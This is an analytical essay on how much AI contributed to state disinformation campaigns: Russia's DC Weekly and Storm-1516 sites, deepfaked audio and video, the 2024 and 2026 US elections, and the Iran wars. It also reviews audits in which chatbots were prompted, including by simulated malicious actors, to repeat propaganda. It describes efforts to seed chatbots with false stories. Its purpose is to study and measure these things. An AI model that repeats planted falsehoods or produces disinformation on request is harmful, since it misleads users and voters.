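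A separate test is easier to interpret. The team used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how well a description such as "The text mentions guns" fitted each article:

| Subject | June 2023, before AI | October 2023, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The war between Israel and Hamas began in October, so the team controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. Coverage of guns and crime still increased. But the operators had also switched sources, taking many stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues argue that AI made this possible, because it could add the desired slant to mainstream reporting and translate Russian articles. They accept that the mix of subjects may have changed by accident.

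For the persuasion test, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and recruited a sample of American adults balanced by age, gender and politics. The analysis covered 880 people. Each participant read one of the articles, said how far they agreed with its main point and rated the website's credibility. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

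AI rewriting let DC Weekly publish far more without any detectable loss of persuasiveness. With ten articles per period, though, the study could have missed a small difference, and the researchers themselves decided what each article's main point was. The survey measured agreement right after reading, among people who had signed up to read, so it can't show whether opinions lasted or whether anyone would have chosen to visit the site. Wack and colleagues also could not rule out that the operators had changed something else in September, such as the number of staff.

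The increase in output may not be the main benefit. Copying and pasting already took very little effort, but it couldn't give the operators text that had the political slant they wanted and that a search engine would fail to match to its source.

### How many people the network reached

By 19 May 2024, the 19 false stories that Sadeghi attributed to the network had 37.7 million views in 16 languages. Most of these stories depended on staged witnesses or forged evidence. An analysis by Pangram Labs for NewsGuard found that the sites had published more than 50,000 articles in under a year. AI wrote most of them, but few people seem to have noticed them, and the 37.7 million views do not measure their reach.

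Recorded Future's analysts reported in June 2024 that the AI-generated articles on the new sites, apart from one French site, had received "little to no amplification" on social media. Stories that people had probably written did much better, and known Russian influence accounts regularly promoted them. The analysts judged that the AI articles were unlikely to affect the election as much as targeted stories would. The judgment was early, since most of the sites were only a few weeks old, and the company expected the operators to hide more targeted stories among the filler later. It is broadly consistent with the Clemson findings, because the filler could persuade people who read it even though hardly anyone shared it.

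The 37.7 million figure is a rough measure of reach even for the invented stories. It counts views of 122,785 posts and articles worldwide, an average of about 300 each, and one person can account for many views. It doesn't separate American voters from people elsewhere, or people who believed the stories from people who didn't. The Highgrove story had 1.3 million views in six days, although NewsGuard had debunked it within hours by asking the former royal butler whom the London Crier cited as its source. He said he had never spoken to anyone about it.

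### Two faked recordings

AI played a more direct part when the operators cloned voices, because the recording itself was the supposed proof. One of the sites, the Miami Chronicle, published audio in which the American diplomats Victoria Nuland and James O'Brien seemed to discuss who should replace the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Sadeghi ran the audio through several detection tools she considered reliable, and they rated it "Unlikely AI-generated". She then asked Hafiz Malik, a digital forensics expert at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, who concluded that it was fabricated.

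A journalist relying only on the software could reasonably have treated the recording as authentic. Sadeghi had reason to keep checking because it came from a site she already suspected. Her evidence that it was fake consists of that origin and one expert's analysis.

The other recording appeared in August 2024, a few weeks after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. A voice resembling Barack Obama's told a Democratic strategist that getting "rid of Trump" would ensure victory over any Republican. The recording seems to have come from an obscure website called DeepStateLeaks before Dougan's network, which had grown to 171 sites, spread it. According to France 24's *Pro-Russia 'news' sites spew incendiary US election falsehoods* (2024), the network's articles appeared to be AI rewrites of a single story. This time several detectors agreed that the audio was AI-generated,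 and NewsGuard also drew on a forensics expert for its verdict.

Sadeghi told AFP, the news agency that wrote the report, that names resembling those of long-established newspapers gave the sites "an air of credibility". That is plausible for someone who arrives from a link. But one operator ran all 171 sites, so they did not each have a separate audience, and AFP gave no figure for how many people heard the recording. AI made both the fake voice and the many versions of the article, which is more than it did for the yacht story, but the yacht story had greater documented political success.

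### Sadeghi's 2025 reports on France and Russian television

After the election, Sadeghi tracked Storm-1516's activity in Europe. Huet, Sadeghi and Labbe (2025), in *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals*, found five false stories about France between December 2024 and March 2025. They appeared in 38,877 posts with 55.8 million views. In the previous four months, NewsGuard had found only one such story, with 845,000 views.

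Evidence of state involvement had also grown. The United States had sanctioned Valery Korovin, whom Huet and colleagues called a key player in Storm-1516. An unnamed European security source told them that the operation had emerged from Prigozhin's Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. VIGINUM, a French government agency, later attributed at least 77 operations to Storm-1516, according to EU DisinfoLab.

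The clearest AI fake in the report accused Brigitte Macron, the French president's wife, of sexually abusing a pupil when she was a teacher. The video seemed to show a former pupil named Lionel Torres. NewsGuard found the real Torres, a civil servant near Lyon, who confirmed that she had taught him but said he had made neither the video nor the accusation. Someone appeared to have placed his face, probably taken from a photograph, over another person's. The lips didn't match the words, and the speaker had a heavy Slavic accent. A similar video in 2024 had used a former student's name to accuse Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

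A face swap removes one weakness of the laundering method, because investigators can no longer trace the person on camera by their real face, as Linvill did with the Cartier "intern." But people still had to find a real pupil and write the accusation for the fake. The word "AI-Fabricated" in the report's title also overstates the evidence, because the report describes signs of AI manipulation in detail only for the Torres video.

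Only 1,284 of the 38,877 posts, or about 3%, came from accounts based in France, so the 55.8 million figure is a poor guide to how many French people saw the stories. It does show that Storm-1516 could reach a large audience without a network of fake news sites, since it had none aimed at France at the time. The AI-written filler prominent in the American campaign therefore can't have been essential. NewsGuard later found 139 fake French sites. *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026) reports that the operation had aimed 30 false claims at France and Germany by February 2026. It gives the audience as "hundreds of millions of viewers", which is more people than live in the two countries, so the number presumably counts views worldwide.

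In September 2025 Sadeghi wrote a commentary about *PolitUkladchik*, a weekly programme that uses AI much more openly. It airs on Zvezda, a television channel owned by the Russian defence ministry. Its makers say AI chooses the topics and generates the video. The host, "Natasha", is an avatar of the television journalist Nataliya Metlina, and the guests are deepfakes of Western leaders. In one episode, a fake Trump proposes to end the war in Ukraine by building a casino in Moscow with golden toilets. Kalev Leetaru, a data scientist who runs an archive of world news, discovered the programme, according to 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated News Satire Show*.

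Sadeghi argued that AI was starting to give the Kremlin both a spectacle and "a shield for plausible deniability". An advertisement for the show supports the point about deniability by warning that the AI's opinions may differ from the editors', though it adds that they usually don't. The deniability is rather weak, because the army's own channel broadcasts the programme and the real Metlina sits in parliament for Vladimir Putin's party. Satire probably offers better cover than AI, because the makers can answer any complaint by saying they were joking.

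The programme also has a different audience from Dougan's sites. It is in Russian and mainly for Russians, as Worldcrunch pointed out. Its caricatures don't depend on anyone mistaking them for real interviews. Maxime Audinet, a French researcher on Russian foreign policy, told the outlet that AI lowers the cost of producing and spreading disinformation. Margarita Simonyan, the head of RT, has said much the same about her network, where several presenters are AI-generated and AI images save the expense of editors.

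## How much of the false content in elections and wars was made with AI

Sadeghi argued that AI made less of the false content in the 2024 elections than people had feared. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), her June 2025 article for the national security site Lawfare, cited analyses that found fears of an AI-driven wave "largely overblown". Most falsehoods that year came from simple video edits, memes and manipulated headlines. She argued that the greater threat was what AI systems absorb and then repeat to users. The counts for 2024 mostly support her first point, but the second is harder to establish. AI fakes have also become much more common in war since she wrote.

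### What chatbots repeat

Chatbots do well on events that many outlets have covered in several languages. When NewsGuard asked the leading ones about the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all except China's DeepSeek correctly blamed Russia. Sadeghi was concerned about data voids, which are topics with little coverage online. In January 2025, Russian state media invented a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen and claimed that a Russian strike had killed him in Ukraine. Hardly anything else online mentioned a person of that name, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

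Some propagandists fill these gaps deliberately. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 sites run from Moscow, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week, mainly for search engines and chatbots to find. Dougan told a Moscow roundtable that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi pointed out that outsiders can't see the results, because private chatbot conversations leave no post to flag and no view count.

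Her main figure comes from NewsGuard's first chatbot audit, in which ten chatbots repeated Storm-1516's stories 31.75% of the time. She dated it to July 2024, but Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024) had already republished the findings on 25 June. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*, analysts asked each chatbot about 19 false stories in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the story was true, and as a "malign actor" asking for disinformation. Of the 570 answers, about 181 repeated a falsehood. The chatbots sometimes repeated falsehoods in response to neutral questions too, but a third of the prompts asked for disinformation, so the overall rate is a poor estimate of the risk to someone asking in good faith.

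NewsGuard then ran the audits regularly with other false claims from the news. The table combines results from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). For the two Augusts, the last column is the remainder.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
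| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | More than 28% | Not public | Not public |

NewsGuard's headline that the rate of false answers nearly doubled is accurate, but it leaves out that chatbots had stopped refusing to answer. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) quotes the company itself giving this explanation. The change also made correct answers more common. Among the questions that chatbots did answer, the error rate rose from about 26% to 35%.

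The results also vary too much from month to month to show a steady trend. The January 2026 audit used only ten false claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated could move the result by ten percentage points. Some failures also don't involve a data void. In June 2025, chatbots repeated a false story that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. NewsGuard found that The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au, both of which it rates as credible, had helped spread the story.

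None of these audits compared chatbots with the search engines they are replacing. NPR and NewsGuard made that comparison in July 2026, using 15 falsehoods that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread. They asked six chatbots two questions about each falsehood, one neutral and one leading. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than search results did. NPR was lenient towards search engines, since it counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the links, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the falsehoods most of the time.

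All 15 falsehoods had already spread on websites and social media. This makes it hard to accept Sadeghi's claim that AI repeating a story is "almost inevitable" once the story has saturated the web. Her point about data voids is better supported. Morgan Wack, who led the DC Weekly study, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools made more errors where reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones plentiful.

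NPR tested only English, and other languages may be worse. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited seven languages and reported failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, although they counted refusals as failures. But Mike Caulfield told NPR that a chatbot had once found him a Turkish-language debunk of a conspiracy theory, the only one that existed.

Google objected that NPR's questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The company has an interest in saying so, but the objection also applies to Sadeghi's argument. An audit estimates how often a chatbot fails when someone asks about a falsehood, but outsiders don't know how many people ask. Without that number, nobody can tell whether chatbots that repeat falsehoods are a greater threat than AI fakes on social media.

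### The 2024 elections

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They judged that 39 involved no intent to deceive. In one, a candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

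Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that AI had not fundamentally changed political misinformation, because falsehoods succeed mainly with people who already want to believe them, and cheaper production doesn't create more of those people.

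The cost argument is convincing for a single fake but weaker for many. Tuquero (2024) reports in *‘Not the AI election’*, a review for PolitiFact, that the robocall imitating Joe Biden before the New Hampshire primary took 20 minutes and $1 to make. A political consultant could easily have paid a voice actor instead, but someone posting dozens of fakes a day from an anonymous account could not easily have done the same. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that the database may be missing many entries, and the German Marshall Fund's list for the same elections has 133.

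Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger collection, covering only the American campaign, for *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*. They started with 414 items from an existing deepfake database, fact-checkers and news alerts for the word "deepfake", and kept 231 that had appeared on social media between May and December 2024: 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. About two-thirds date from six days in mid-August, around the Democratic convention. The researchers linked such spikes to major campaign events. Because so many items come from a single week, the collection is thin evidence about the rest of the campaign. It also contains only deepfakes, so it can't show what share of election falsehoods involved AI.

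Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers rated on its platforms during the year's major elections. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, found that misleading content made without AI, such as crude video edits, was seven times as common as AI-generated content in the US election. Meta sells AI tools and had reason to play down the problem, but the News Literacy Project had no such interest and also found AI in a minority of cases. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study AI and the news, likewise judged the fears about elections exaggerated.

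Researchers disagree about why AI played such a small part. Kapoor and Narayanan say misinformation depends on demand, which technology doesn't change. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who helps run a database of political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that detection, public awareness and bans had all mattered. If he is right, the low numbers of 2024 depended partly on precautions that companies and governments could later abandon.

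The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, drew on 300 posts to argue that the reassuring verdicts leave out the confusion AI caused about what was real. In two well-known examples from the campaign, Donald Trump falsely said that AI had generated a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters, and Mark Robinson, a Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for offensive comments that CNN had traced to him. A count of AI fakes would exclude both cases because neither involved one. The 300 posts illustrate the confusion but can't show how many voters shared it.

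### The 2026 midterms

NewsGuard's tracker for the 2026 midterms did not establish how many of the false claims it recorded involved AI. By 26 October it had recorded 32 false claims and 432 appearances of them on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Fourteen of the claims alleged election fraud, and 17 started on X.

AI was much more visible in the campaigns' own advertising. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertisements, had identified 220 AI-generated ones worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated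 Political Ads* (2026) reported that most of the AI-generated advertisements came from Republican campaigns.

The $137 million shows that AI imagery had become an ordinary campaign tool within two years, and that American candidates were paying for it openly while much of the research focused on covert foreign operations. It does not measure disinformation, because an advertisement can use AI without making a false claim.

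Some of the precautions that Schiff credited also looked weaker by then. Meta had announced in January 2025 that it would end its US fact-checking programme. In the spring of 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, got all six image generators it tested to produce fake election material. When it repeated the test in October, only one company had improved significantly.

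### From old footage to AI fakes in the Iran wars

In the autumn of 2023, fact-checkers found that old and miscaptioned footage far outnumbered AI fakes in the Israel-Hamas war. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, expected the same when Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Factnameh's *The First AI War* reports that its staff looked for recycled pictures of the explosions in Tehran and found none. Residents were posting so much real footage that nobody needed old material.

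The AI fakes came after Iran fired missiles back. The Tehran Times, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, posted a video of a ruined Tel Aviv from a TikTok account specialising in AI-generated scenes of destruction. State television broadcast a picture of an Israeli F-35 jet that had supposedly been shot down. A detection tool rated the picture as 98% likely to be AI-generated. Iranian officials and media repeated the claim that Israeli jets had been shot down for weeks before state television withdrew it on 10 July.

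Factnameh considers this the first major war in which generative AI was central to misinformation. PolitiFact reported that Emmanuelle Saliba of the detection company GetReal similarly called it the first use of generative AI "at scale during a conflict". Neither gave a count, and PolitiFact found that people were also sharing old images and videos.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and this time several organisations published numbers on false content. By 13 March, Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) had identified at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images. Of the 17 viral posts it fact-checked in full, ten relied on real pictures or footage and seven on fabricated material. One clip said to show Tel Aviv actually showed a 2015 warehouse fire in China, and Full Fact had already debunked it twice during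 other wars.

Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, thought AI played a larger role. On 4 March he said the war "might have already broken the record" for viral AI fakes in a conflict, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. The New York Times then counted more than 110 unique AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks. They came from platforms including X, TikTok and Facebook and reached millions of people, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*. Stuart Thompson and Alexander Cardia wrote the Times article, and Art of the Prank's *You Say You Want a Revolution* (2026) reproduces its opening. Thompson had also co-written the newspaper's more dismissive 2023 article on AI fakes in the Israel-Hamas war.

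NewsGuard followed the war longest. By 28 August, its *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) had listed 151 false claims, most of them favourable to Iran. Marchl and colleagues wrote that the claims had moved from misrepresented photos and videos towards AI-generated imagery, but their public page doesn't give the number of each. Sadeghi is not among the page's eleven authors.

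The change since 2023 is probably real. Thompson and NewsGuard had both covered the earlier war, so a change of observer can't easily explain why they found more AI this time. The tools had also improved, and Sardarizadeh said in a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News that anyone could now make a video of an attack that an untrained viewer would struggle to recognise as fake. X's payments to users added to the supply. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* noted that X pays users according to how many impressions their posts receive.

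It is less clear that AI changed what people falsely claimed. One popular story was that Iran had hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. Full Fact debunked an AI image of the ship on fire, while NewsGuard debunked the same story illustrated with a 2025 video and a 2013 photograph. Propagandists could illustrate the story with or without AI, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about demand.

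### The rumour that Netanyahu was dead

In the second week of the war, a rumour that Netanyahu had died owed more to disbelief in real footage than to any fake. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traced it to 9 March, when people claimed that an Iranian missile had killed Netanyahu's brother. Two days later Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting. Then the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, left a television interview because the president wanted him, and a post presenting this as proof of Netanyahu's death drew 8.3 million views. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, though that count includes posts mocking or correcting the rumour.

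At least one video that circulated was probably an AI fake. It showed a man resembling Netanyahu lying on rubble. But people also dismissed Netanyahu's real press conference as fake because he supposedly had a sixth finger, and he replied with a clip of himself holding up both hands in a café. Sceptics then argued that his coffee should have spilled and that the till showed the year 2024.

GetReal found no sign of AI in the café video. Two Northwestern University researchers, V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, got mixed results from their own analysis, although they read the date on the till as 2026. Simpler and more persuasive evidence came from the café, which posted its own pictures of the visit, and from PolitiFact, which matched the beams and shelves to a September 2025 video of the same room.

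The suspicion was wrong but had some basis. Earlier in the war, Netanyahu's account had posted a video of him addressing Iranians in Farsi, which he doesn't speak. According to the EBU, fact-checkers at Spanish public television found that the images were real but the voice was AI-generated.

Something similar happened after a primary school in Minab, Iran, was bombed on the first day of the war. For hours, the chatbot Grok wrongly identified a real photograph of the destruction as old, and users cited its answer to accuse news organisations of a hoax. Meanwhile, the Iranian embassy in Austria posted an AI-generated picture of a bloodstained schoolbag. Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher who studies Iran's use of AI, told PolitiFact that exposing such fakes "now provides ammunition" to people who deny that the bombing happened. Rigot and Alimardani argued in a later article, *Generative AI and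 Atrocity Denial in War* (2026), that every side in a war can use AI to raise this kind of doubt.

### Why the counts do not form a trend

Meta's figure of less than 1% for 2024 can't be compared with Full Fact's eight AI images out of 23 items in March 2026, so the two don't show that AI's share of falsehoods rose to about a third. Meta's percentage was of all the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms around major elections, including written claims. Full Fact's 23 items were viral pictures and videos about one war that its staff had chosen to examine. The New York Times looked only for AI fakes, so its count of 110 can't show what share of false content was made with AI.

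NewsGuard and the New York Times also counted different things. NewsGuard counts a false claim once, however many pictures illustrate it, while the Times counted each unique image or video. A hundred different AI pictures of the same burning ship could therefore add one to NewsGuard's count and a hundred to the Times's.

Researchers also differ on what counts as AI content. WIRED's database includes honest uses of AI, and NewsGuard's list includes the real missile photograph with the AI-added "Epstein Island" inscription. Text is even harder to classify. Mina (2026) reports in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that in October 2026 OpenAI exposed an Iran-based operation that had placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented authors. Its operators used ChatGPT to revise English-language articles, which a count of fake images would miss.

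None of these figures measures whether a falsehood changed a belief or a vote. Surveys come closer. Each month, NewsGuard and the polling company YouGov ask a representative sample of Americans about the month's top three false claims. Across seven months of 2025, nearly half believed at least one, according to beSpacific's *Nearly Half of Americans in 2025 Believed False Claims*. But finding out what caused those beliefs would take experiments like the one on DC Weekly's articles.
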